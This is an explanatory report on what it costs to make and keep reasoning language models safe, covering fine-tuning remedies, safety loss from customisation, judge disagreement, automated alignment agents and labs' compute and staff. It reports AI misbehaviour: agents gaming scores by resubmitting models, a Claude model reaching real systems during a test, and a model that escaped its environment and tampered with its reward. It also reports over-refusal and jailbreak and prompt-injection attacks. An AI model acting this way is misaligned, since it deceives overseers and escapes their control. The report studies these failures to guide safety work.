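SAFEPATH trains the model to begin its chain of thought with the eight-token phrase "Let's think about safety first" when a request is harmful. In the harmful examples, the training loss covers only those tokens, so the examples don't train the model to refuse or to stop thinking. Jeung and colleagues trained the 7B model on 400 harmful prompts in 4.1 minutes. They trained the 8B model in 1.5 minutes on 40 harmful prompts and 40 maths problems with R1's correct solutions. Even if the longer run used all eight of their server's 48 GB GPUs, it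 took little more than half a GPU-hour.

On BeaverTails, a standard set of harmful questions, the 8B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 36.2% to 7.7%. The success rate of PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording a request until it gets through, fell from 95% to 26.3%. The group says that SAFEPATH doesn't sacrifice reasoning, which overstates the result a little. The 7B model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, barely fell, but the 8B model's fell from 90.4% to 84.0%, a difference of 32 problems that is probably too large to be chance.

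The exact wording of the opening matters too. When Jeung and colleagues replaced it with "I think it's a harmful request", the 8B model's MATH500 score fell to 47.6%. The model had begun to produce the sentence on maths problems as well, and it stopped working on the problems it had labelled harmful.

The group's most useful result for a small developer may be the version that requires no training. They inserted the same eight tokens at the start of every chain of thought while the model ran, which any company that runs its own model can do in an afternoon. The 8B model's average harmfulness on two benchmarks fell from 36.8 to 15.3, compared with 3.9 for the trained version. The 32B model's fell from 25.9 to 11.8, and its average reasoning accuracy changed little, from 74.9% to 74.1%.

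### Why a low-rank update might avoid the tax

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained on the refusal dataset that had done so much damage in Huang's experiment, but with LoRA instead of updating all the weights. They used two GPUs for the 7B and 8B distilled models and four for the 14B, half as many as full fine-tuning took. In their plots, the LoRA models are about as safe as the fully fine-tuned ones and reason nearly as well as the originals. The 14B model dropped slightly on coding and the 8B model on AIME, a maths competition, while the 7B model improved a little.

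They got this with a rank of 1, the smallest possible. The change to each weight matrix is then a single column of numbers b multiplied by a single row a. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, that is only 8,192 trainable numbers. When an input x arrives, the matrix's output changes by a constant times

b (a · x)

The product a · x measures how far the input points in the direction a. If harmful requests produce inputs that point that way, the update adds b to the output and steers the model towards refusal. If a maths problem produces inputs at right angles to a, then a · x is zero and the layer behaves as it did before. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activations can largely control refusal, so an update in one direction may be enough. Full fine-tuning changes many more directions. In the 14B model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that its updates had an effective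 rank of around 40 to 100 in most layers, which makes them more likely to disturb something that reasoning depends on.

They also proved a version of this for a simplified linear model. Let r be the rank that the developer allows and s the rank that the safety task needs, with r at least as large as s. Let D be the effective number of directions over which the old skill is spread, and C the error of a model that lacks the skill entirely. Then, apart from a term that becomes negligible,

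error on the old skill ≤ C × (r − s)/D

With three ranks too many and a D of 118.5, the error is at most 2.5% of C. If D is only 1.2, the formula guarantees nothing. Full fine-tuning in the same model produces an error of at least C, so the old skill is lost. Reasoning plausibly has a large D. But the proof assumes that the old and new tasks use directions at right angles to each other, and this key assumption may not hold in a real model.

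The title of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's paper claims too much. In's group also used low-rank updates, with a rank of 16, but training on plain refusals without the structured reasoning still cut the 7B model's reasoning average from 72.6 to 55.8. The theory does predict more damage from a higher rank, but the two groups also trained different layers at different learning rates, so the comparison can't show that rank made the difference. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA did not give a good trade-off on a 1.5B assistant without reasoning training. They didn't test harmless questions that sound dangerous, where a model trained only on refusals is most likely to fail.

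Researchers have continued to work on the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the remedies it covered still left a slight loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) listed R1-ACT among the existing remedies and proposed another, and *SAVeR²* (2026) added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

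### How much the scores can tell

Most of these safety scores come from another model, and different judge models give different results. Three groups tested the 8B model, before any safety fine-tuning, on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Jeung and colleagues used GPT-4o to apply a rubric to 60 prompts and got a harmfulness score of 37%. Wang and colleagues used Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, which classified 41% of the answers as unsafe. The figure was 76% when In and colleagues used an ordinary Llama assistant to judge whether the model had complied with each request. Some of the difference is real, because complying doesn't always produce a dangerous answer, but a developer could report any of the three numbers.

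The choice of safety measure also affects how good a method looks. Wang's group reported that the STAR-1 8B model gave unsafe answers to 7% of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. When In's group tested the same model on that benchmark, it complied with 36%. R1-ACT did clearly better in their test, complying with 21%, but when GPT-4o judged the safety of the answers, they described the two methods only as competitive.

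Reasoning scores are noisy as well. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a model that gets 40% right has a standard error of about 9 points. When In's group added an instruction to check for harm first, the AIME score of a 7B model trained on SafeChain rose from 16.7% to 46.7%, while the score of the 7B model without SafeChain training fell from 43.3% to 26.7%. A safety instruction is unlikely to have made one model that much better at maths and the other that much worse. These tests can detect a loss of 31 points, but they can't distinguish STAR-1's average loss of 1.1 points from zero.

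The tests also cover a narrow part of safety. They mostly check whether a model refuses familiar kinds of harmful request, and Huang and colleagues drew their training and test questions from the same collection. None of the four methods was tested on an agent, a model that uses tools and takes actions over many steps. Harm from an agent may come from a sequence of requests that each look ordinary. R1-ACT was tested only in English, and only on models with up to 14 billion parameters because the group ran out of computing resources. STAR-1 and the untrained version of SAFEPATH were tested on models with up to 32 billion. A developer with a much larger model would have to assume that the results still hold at that size, and would also face the memory problem.

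### What other people had paid for

The prices above cover only the final runs. Jeung and colleagues estimate that their whole project, including development and evaluation, took about 2,000 GPU-hours, thousands of times as many as the final fine-tune. At 53 cents an hour, that is about $1,060. Generating the training data need not add much. If R1's 40,961 responses for STAR-1 were as long as the average example in the final dataset, 359 tokens, they totaled about 15 million tokens and would cost $147 at an assumed $10 per million. A small company could afford all of this, but only because others had already written the harmful requests, trained R1 and GPT-4o, and released the distilled models.

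The homework company also may not be able to use the results. Both Wang's and In's groups release their data and code for non-commercial research, so the company would have to rebuild the datasets from sources with suitable licences. SAFEPATH is easier to copy, because its harmful prompts, maths problems and distilled models all come with licences that allow commercial use. But training a chatbot to "think about safety first" doesn't teach it what the new rule requires it to say about self-harm. The company could probably adapt R1-ACT's structure by replacing the sentence on harm with one on whether the user seems to be under 18, but it would still have to write its own examples.

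A company choosing a model now might not need to close this gap. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), from researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. It found that post-training and distillation may systematically weaken safety, which fits the experience with R1. But the three safest models were all open-weight reasoning models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking.

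## Safety lost in customisation, and the cost of checking for it

Most small developers who fine-tune a model do so for reasons other than safety. The homework company might train its chatbot on 10,000 transcripts of good tutoring so that it explains fractions the way a patient teacher would. This training can weaken the refusals that the original developer trained in, even though the transcripts contain nothing harmful and nobody at the company means to change the refusals.

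In a 2023 study, Xiangyu Qi, Peter Henderson and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, on popular datasets with no harmful content. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), reports that several of those datasets made the models answer harmful requests significantly more often. People can also remove a model's safety training on purpose, in minutes and for very little money. The accidental loss was smaller, but it affects developers who have no reason to look for it, and screening the training data for harmful content won't prevent it because the data contains none.

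Part of the explanation is that the training loss covers only the new task. It rewards the model for predicting the tutor's next word, but not for still refusing to help build a bomb. Both behaviours depend on the same weights, so an update that improves one can disturb the other.

### How much a harmless dataset can undo

To measure the loss properly, researchers need to know what safety training a model had before customisation, and developers rarely publish that. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore built their own assistants for *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained Llama 2 7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations, mixed with up to 7,774 harmful prompts and the answers Meta's assistant gave to them. This took about ten hours on eight GPUs, which would cost $236 at the November price.

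They then fine-tuned the assistants on one of two harmless datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 general instructions with answers, and SAMSum has 16,000 messenger-style chats with summaries. For a standard set of 300 harmful prompts, the table shows the share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe.

| Safety examples in the original training | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
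| None | 63% | 55% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 56% | 49% |
| 5,000 | 7% | 41% | 37% |
| 7,774 | 3% | 32% | 30% |

Fine-tuning on SAMSum, a chat-summarisation dataset, made the safest assistant about nine times as likely to give an unsafe answer. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the assistant trained with 1,000 safety examples was no safer than one that had never been given any. Using a larger model didn't help, as the 13B version trained with all the safety examples went from 9% unsafe answers to 53% after fine-tuning on SAMSum.

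Hsiung and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning damages safety more when the task data resemble the safety data. They ranked the safety examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the task data, then trained some assistants on the most similar examples and others on the least similar. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the assistants trained on the most similar examples were less safe in all 16 comparisons, across four models, by 1 to 20 points. With 300 prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 4 points, so many of the individual gaps could be chance, but it is hard to explain all 16 going the same way by chance.

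A small developer can do little with this finding, because applying it means comparing its task data with the original safety data, which it usually can't see. The group suggests that companies selling fine-tuning as a service could run the comparison for their customers and pick the model least at risk.

### Changes in both directions

Fine-tuning changes more than a model's refusals. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, 2026) fine-tuned four assistants with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on either maths or programming, and measured 15 kinds of behaviour before and after. These included truthfulness, flattery, stereotyping, following instructions, and answers to questions about accepting correction or being shut down.

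They compared supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions against reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is also used in the last stage of Tülu 3. Supervised fine-tuning shifted the behaviour scores by 5.0 points on average and reinforcement learning by 1.5. Of 60 combinations of model and measure, 18 showed a clear change after supervised fine-tuning and 3 after reinforcement learning.

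Supervised fine-tuning had its largest effects on safety, factual accuracy and the questions about control. Of the changes, 28 were for the better and 30 for the worse. Some results got steadily worse as training went on. One 3B model's score for following instructions had dropped 7 points by the first check during maths training and 12 by the end. Some models became more flattering early in training and then partly recovered. Stopping the training early is therefore unlikely to avoid the problem, because much of the change has happened by the time the model has learned the task.

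All three shifts after reinforcement learning were in Llama 3.1 8B. It resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it invented facts much more often. That would be a serious fault in a homework chatbot, and no test of refusals would detect it. Elcock and colleagues trained each combination of model, method and dataset only once, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

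### What the remedies cost and recover

The simplest remedy is to mix some safety examples into the task data. When Hsiung and colleagues made them 3% of the SAMSum data, about 480 examples, the rate of unsafe answers from their safest 7B assistant fell from 30% to 3%, its rate before fine-tuning. With Alpaca, the same proportion lowered the rate only from 32% to 22%. The extra training takes about 3% more compute, and the examples already exist. The group didn't test whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests, as R1's distilled models did after training on the small safety datasets.

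Another method tested was to put a secret phrase in every safety example, which the company later places ahead of every conversation. When these examples made up 1% of the data, the share of unsafe answers fell to 4% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 2% after fine-tuning on SAMSum. However, the Alpaca model's score for general quality fell from 5.96 to 5.26 out of 10.

Another remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Training then minimises

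task loss + β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for the next token differ from the original's, and β sets how much that matters. With β at 0.5, Elcock and colleagues cut the average shift in two 3B models from 4.7 points to 2.3. The penalty can't tell good changes from bad ones, so it reverses some improvements too.

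It also needs a frozen copy of the original model, which takes another 16 GB of memory for 8 billion parameters, and a forward pass through that copy for every token. The extra pass raises the 6 in the formula for training compute to 8, which adds a third, or about 16 cents, to a 49-cent fine-tune. But the company also has to choose β and run another round of tests for each value it tries.

Reinforcement learning preserved behaviour better than the penalty did, but it took more computation. For the maths task, the model generated 16 solutions to each problem, or 307,200 over the whole run, while supervised fine-tuning processed about 22,500 examples. Reinforcement learning also works only where a program can check the answer. The homework company could use it to train the chatbot in algebra, but not to teach it a kinder tone.

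Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, designed a narrower penalty. They trained two Qwen2.5 assistants on 10,000 long chains of thought about maths, code and other problems. None of this material was harmful, but the rate of harmful answers roughly doubled. The models' internal activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after training, and a simple classifier reading those of the 7B model could separate the two with 98% accuracy. Training had broken the link between recognising harm and refusing, much as in the R1 distilled models.

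The group's remedy starts from the average difference between a model's activations when it refuses and when it complies, a direction S in each layer. If h is a layer's activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in the original, training minimises

task loss + γ × average over chosen layers of ((h − h₀) · S)²

The model can change as much as it likes at right angles to S and pays only for moving along it.

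| | 3B: original | 3B: fine-tuned | 3B: with penalty | 7B: original | 7B: fine-tuned | 7B: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 29.7% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 4.2% | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 15.0% |

Safety recovered completely. The claim that reasoning survived is weaker, because the fine-tuning had barely improved it and both models finished slightly below their original GPQA scores. Drops of that size could be due to chance on a test of 448 questions.

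A 7B run of this length, with LoRA and an additional forward pass for the original model's activations, would take a little under three hours on an H100 and cost about $8. Choosing the layers takes skill. On the 3B model, the group's first choice of seven layers failed because the model shifted in later layers instead, so they had to diagnose the problem and retrain with 14. They also searched for a suitable γ. An engineer who had never worked with a model's internals would struggle with this.

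A developer can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, computed a small patch from an original assistant and added it to public models that other people had fine-tuned from the same family. Making a patch takes a minute or two on a single older GPU and needs no training. The patch raised the average safety score of eight 1B Llama models by 8.5 points. Four 8B models gained 1.3 points but lost 4.4 on a measure of how often they accept harmless requests. Testing the patch took 15 benchmarks and three judge models, which was a much bigger job than making it.

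### A bill for every version

Elcock and colleagues report using about 550 hours on A100 GPUs and 1,500 on A40s, which are smaller cards with 48 GB of memory. Training took the largest share, followed by evaluation. An A100 is older and slower than an H100, so $2.95 an hour should more than cover it. For cards like the A40, the top of December's price range was 53 cents an hour.

| | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
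|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 550 | $2.95 | $1,623 |
| A40 | 1,500 | $0.53 | $795 |
| Total | 2,050 | | $2,418 |

That paid for a research programme that, by my count of the design, produced 28 fine-tuned models at about $86 each, so the total would be misleading as the price of a single chatbot.

 Each went through a suite of more than 100,000 questions, although only about 550 of those tested whether it refuses harmful requests.

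The homework company can afford $86, but it has to pay for testing again whenever it changes its base model or training data, because results from one model or dataset are a poor guide to the next. Zhu and colleagues looked for the same pattern, safety falling while reasoning held up, but did not find it in a 14B Qwen2.5 model, a 4B model from Google, a 3B model from Mistral, or the 3B Qwen2.5 model with a different maths dataset.

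Suppose it updates the chatbot every month and changes its base model twice a year, which makes 14 versions. At $86 each, the GPU bill is $1,204 a year. Reading the answers costs far more. If a model gives bad answers to a share p of the test prompts, the earlier formula for detecting a change of Δ becomes

n ≈ 8p(1 − p)/Δ²

The company needs about 1,800 prompts to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. With 300, it could detect only a rise of about five percentage points or more. Reading 1,800 answers at two minutes each and $50 an hour costs $3,000, or $42,000 for 14 versions. That is about twice the cost of the $20,000 fine-tune, or about a tenth of a cent for each of the company's 36.5 million requests a year.

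A judge model can do most of the reading for a few dollars, but the results depend on which judge is used. Han and Takahashi used three open-weight judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and all three agreed on only about 22% of answers. For the smallest chatbots, relying on one judge instead of the majority could change the patch's measured effect from a safety gain to a loss. The company would still need a person to check a sample of the answers, and to check more when the judges disagree.

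### What model cards reveal about testing

Nobody has good figures on how often small developers run such tests. The best evidence comes from model cards, the descriptions developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,111 cards and found that developers filled in the training section most often, while evaluation and limitations were among the sections they most often left empty.

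Safety documentation is now more common among popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 and found safety-related content for 75.2% of them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found that about 65% covered safety evaluation. Both reviews found much of this content superficial. Chae and colleagues describe safety sections that warn of harmful output without giving a test procedure or any observed failures. A downstream developer can't use such a warning as a baseline for its own tests.

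The most-downloaded models come largely from big companies, though. Han and Takahashi looked at 2,688 public models that people had fine-tuned from four small open-weight ones, which is closer to what a ten-person company does. They filtered the model cards by keyword and had a language model read those that remained. By its count, 1,060 cards explained the training method and 147, or 5.5% of all 2,688, mentioned safety aims or measures. Even that figure overstates the care taken, because it includes cards that announced the removal of refusals. But some developers may test without writing it down, and the sample excludes companies that keep their fine-tuned models private.

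A safety note on a model's card is also a poor guide to its behaviour. One 1B Llama model in the audit was trained on an Nvidia content-safety dataset, and its card mentions content safety, yet it scored 14 points lower on safety than Meta's own assistant. In the layer the researchers measured, its weights differ from the assistant's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the weights of Meta's raw pretrained model do. Its maker probably started from the raw model, which had no refusal behaviour to preserve.

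This also affects the audit's headline figure. Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama models, but that average includes the raw model and two fine-tunes with the same 18.3% difference. Without those three, the average loss is 0.9 points, but the remaining models still ranged from a 6-point gain to a 6-point loss.

Among the Qwen models, the larger problem was over-refusal. Compared with the original, a model trained to use software tools scored 18 points higher on safety but 30 points lower on accepting harmless requests. A developer who tested only whether it refused harmful requests would have missed that drop and seen the model as much improved.

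### What free test suites save

Developers can now use existing tools for some of this work. Inspect, a free software framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, runs a model through a set of questions, scores the answers by rule or with a judge model, and keeps a readable record. It can already run many published benchmarks. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, supplies prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including suicide and self-harm, and a way of grading systems against reference models. MLCommons publishes a sample of the prompts but keeps the official test set hidden so that developers can't train on it.

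With Inspect, an engineer doesn't have to build and debug a test system, and with ready-made prompts, the company doesn't have to pay someone to write them. Writing 1,000 test prompts would cost $8,300 at ten minutes each, the rate assumed for the company's training examples.

The developer still has to pay for the computing, choose a judge, read a sample of the answers and decide what score is good enough to release. It also needs more than one test. AILuminate bases its grades on unsafe answers, so a chatbot that refused everything would do well on it. The developer would therefore need a separate test of harmless requests, such as XSTest, and its own tests of homework help.

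No general test suite covers the homework company's rule. A self-harm test can show whether the chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt herself, but not whether it responds as the rule requires. To test for romantic role-play, somebody at the company has to write whole conversations in which a user who seems to be fourteen keeps pushing for it. The company can reuse these conversations to test every version it releases, whereas its fine-tuned weights will be useless on next year's base model.

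## Who holds safety capacity: the largest laboratories' compute, staff and access

If retraining is expensive, safety work is likely to be concentrated in the few laboratories that can pay for it. The costs described so far are mixed evidence for this. University groups made R1's distilled models much safer for a few dollars of compute, but the homework company could spend $42,000 a year paying people to read test answers. An organisation's safety capacity is its ability to find a safety failure, fix it, verify the fix and bear the delay while the work goes on. A company that can fix a failure but never finds it will still sell an unsafe chatbot. Money buys some parts of this capacity more easily than others.

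Retraining costs mostly affect a developer's ability to fix safety problems. Anthropic, one of the richest laboratories, has tested how much AI agents can lower the cost of fixing them by doing the research.

### Agents that search for a fix

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten safety failures out of small open-weight models. The failures were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake), deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), social bias and privacy violations.

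For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted its code to a monitoring model, which rejected anything that used test questions or copied a stronger model's answers. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one H200 to train the target model, which had 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program tested the result, and all five agents could see the score before trying again.

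For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

It then took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't do well by fixing a single benchmark.

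The agent with the winning method for deception worked on a 2B model from Google that stated a fact correctly when asked plainly but went along with a falsehood planted in the prompt. The agent built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the planted statement was true. It then used LoRA to train the model to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, with answers that came almost entirely from the model itself. This closed 82% of the gap.

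Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap across the ten failures. The best method for each failure also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the humans submitted written proposals for the team to run, and couldn't see the scores or adjust their methods. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and picking the best favours lucky ones. Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger than it is. For deception, it compares 85% for the agents with 20% for the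 humans, but the 20% is the average for human proposals. The same summary puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent results as directly comparable.

### What a search costs

Each agent costs about $4 an hour in fees for running Claude, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. The table also includes GPU time at the November price of $2.95 an hour, although an H200 may cost somewhat more. The last column covers a larger experiment where the agents worked on ten problems at once in a 32B or a 72B model. Three of these problems, including deception and sycophancy, are also among the ten failures above, while others, such as self-harm and child safety, were new.

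| | One failure, small model | Ten problems at once, 32B or 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents and time | 5 for 48 hours | 12 for seven days |
| Agent fees | $960 | $8,064 |
| GPU-hours for training | 240 | 16,128 |
| GPU cost | $708 | $47,578 |
| Total | $1,668 | $55,642 |

Scoring the trained models costs extra. In the 32B experiment, an auditing model held 548 conversations with each of 340 trained versions, or about 186,000 in all, which would add $18,600 at an assumed ten cents per conversation. An earlier Anthropic project also suggests that $1,668 is too low an estimate for the small search. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent about $18,000 on 800 agent-hours of research on training a strong model with a weaker one's labels, or $22 an hour including compute. At that rate, the small search would cost $5,280.

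The homework company could afford $5,280. Anthropic has released the code, and a company can rent both the agents and the GPUs, so the automation lowers the price for outsiders, at least for failures that someone already knows how to measure. It also gives them methods they might not have tried. The homework company, for example, was planning to use supervised fine-tuning. On sycophancy, agents limited to plain supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, compared with 26% for agents free to use any method, though this comparison covers one model and one run of each kind.

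No benchmark exists for the company's rule, and one home-made test wouldn't be enough. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on it. Of two related benchmarks, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the other 12% worse. The main experiments used three to five benchmarks per failure and held back another, with around 200 questions in each. Matching that would require the company to write 800 to 1,200 test cases. At ten minutes each, they would cost $6,700 to $10,000, more than the search.

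Agents can also do part of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) released an agent that starts from one example of a bad answer. It proposes variations on the request that might produce the same failure, generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless versions of each, and uses the results to decide what to try next. Then it searches for a good mix of training data and settings. On a 7B Qwen model, this lowered sycophancy on an outside benchmark from 68% to 42%, with no clear loss on two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

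It worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B. The agent had to use ordinary material for 85% of the training data to preserve the model's existing knowledge, and the rate of sycophantic answers fell by little more than two points. With the settings that had worked for Qwen, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. The judge model in these experiments also needed a description of the expected answer, which a qualified person still has to write for cases such as a fourteen-year-old who mentions self-harm.

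### Checking the agents' work

The agents' fixes had side effects that a small developer might not catch. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if its score on any of three capability tests was clearly below the original model's. But each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a method could pass despite an 11-point drop. The chosen methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The method for reward hacking also lowered the score on grade-school maths by 10 points, which would be a poor trade-off for a homework chatbot. The developer would need about 2,100 questions to detect a three-point drop from a score of 60%.

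A monitoring model read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found that agents had cheated in 39, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The cheating was easy to catch because the agents tended to write down what they were doing. Checking is harder when no benchmark can settle whether a method works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research may then look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A rich laboratory can hire more reviewers, but they may all miss the same errors.

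One of the experiments was possible only inside Anthropic because it required the weights of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so an outsider without them couldn't repeat it however much they spent. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for this stronger model before it had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 approaches. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That claim needs some caution because Sonnet 5 optimised its data for the same audit that produced the score, and the audit covers only ten failures.

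Access to a production system also lets researchers check whether an idea that worked on a small model still works there. Wen and colleagues took one of their agents' best ideas from a 4B model to Anthropic's training infrastructure, where it gained half a point, within the noise. An outside researcher who had stopped at the 4B model would have published the better result without learning that it did not hold up in production.

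### Failures that money did not find

In April 2026, a Claude model gained access to real computer systems when it was supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, no one noticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another lapse, which lasted eleven months.

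Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It also describes staff dismissing warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A shortage of compute seems unlikely to explain either the limited checking or the dismissed warnings.

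Finding a failure also depends on knowing what to look for. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use datasets for red teaming, which means attacking a model to expose its faults. They found that the practitioners' idea of risk led them to overlook the setting, the kind of interaction and the particular user. They warn that if a dataset contains no prompts about young people's concerns, testers may never examine the related harms. The homework company knows what teenagers ask its chatbot, so it can probably recognise a bad answer to a worried student sooner than a laboratory serving everyone.

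A university can be at a disadvantage in studying failures that begin in training. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own tasks with flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. A university could copy the idea, but not with those tasks, because they came from Anthropic's private training runs.

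Outside testers also depend on the laboratory's permission. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused all external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models. It later resumed them and asked every organisation doing this work to commit to security practices. The pause was understandable, since the failures had happened in outside test environments, but even an evaluator with plenty of money and skilled staff would have had to stop.

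### Staff and time

Anthropic can move more people to a problem than most companies employ, while the homework company would have to stop all its work to free ten. Starting in April 2026, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers moved from training to safeguards. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. Much of this work protected Anthropic's systems from attack, so not all 150 engineers were working on making models behave better.

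The laboratory can also delay its work for safety. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. After the summer's incidents, it paused higher-risk training for several weeks. It then postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading American laboratories are often only a few months apart.

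But Anthropic could keep selling its existing models while it waited. If the homework company had to switch off its only product for six weeks, it would have no revenue to pay its staff. At $10,000 a month for each of ten people, salaries alone would cost about $140,000, seven times as much as the $20,000 fine-tune. The company could survive the delay more easily if it had a safeguard that let it keep the chatbot running.

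A large laboratory can also shift compute between uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single laboratory over 18 months in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. The laboratory starts with 50% of its compute on research into stronger models, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. In the model, research speed depends on the square root of the compute devoted to it.

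A laboratory can take extra safety compute from customers, who then get worse service, or from research into stronger models, which then takes longer. Slower research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that is freed when the research ends. Gan finds that the less harmful source depends on how much of that freed compute customers can use. The laboratory should take the extra safety compute from customers if they would end up with more than 63.5% of the total, and from research otherwise.

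In the main scenario, customers receive 11.5% less service during the 18 months than they otherwise would, and the chance of a catastrophic loss of control falls from 75% to 51%. The 75% is an assumption, so the 51% is not a forecast. The 5% for safety is also an assumption and is not evidence of what any laboratory spends.

Under the model, a laboratory might lose little by doing more safety work. If it doubled safety's share of compute to 10% by taking from research, research's share would fall from 50% to 45%. Research would slow by about 5%, since √(45/50) is roughly 0.95, and with compute growing throughout, the 18 months would become about 18 months and 18 days. The homework company has no comparable compute to reallocate, and extra GPUs wouldn't give its engineer more time.

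### Whether cost is the cause

DeepSeek's distilled models are the best evidence that cost alone doesn't explain the concentration of safety capacity. They were much less safe than ordinary assistants from the same model families, and STAR-1's training, at about $3 for the 8B model, more than closed the gap. DeepSeek could afford to train R1, so it could certainly have paid for this too. Choice therefore explains the gap better than cost does. DeepSeek may have regarded the distilled models as research releases that didn't need an assistant's safeguards.

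The same case shows that small groups can lead in developing methods, since universities developed the cheap fixes. But they relied on open weights from models that richer organisations had trained, which let them do work they could never have paid to do from scratch.

How much compute rich laboratories devote to safety also depends on their choices. In 2023, as Gan notes, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI later gave a figure of up to 16% of compute for safety reasoning, but this concerns safeguards in some of its launches and doesn't show whether the company kept its pledge.

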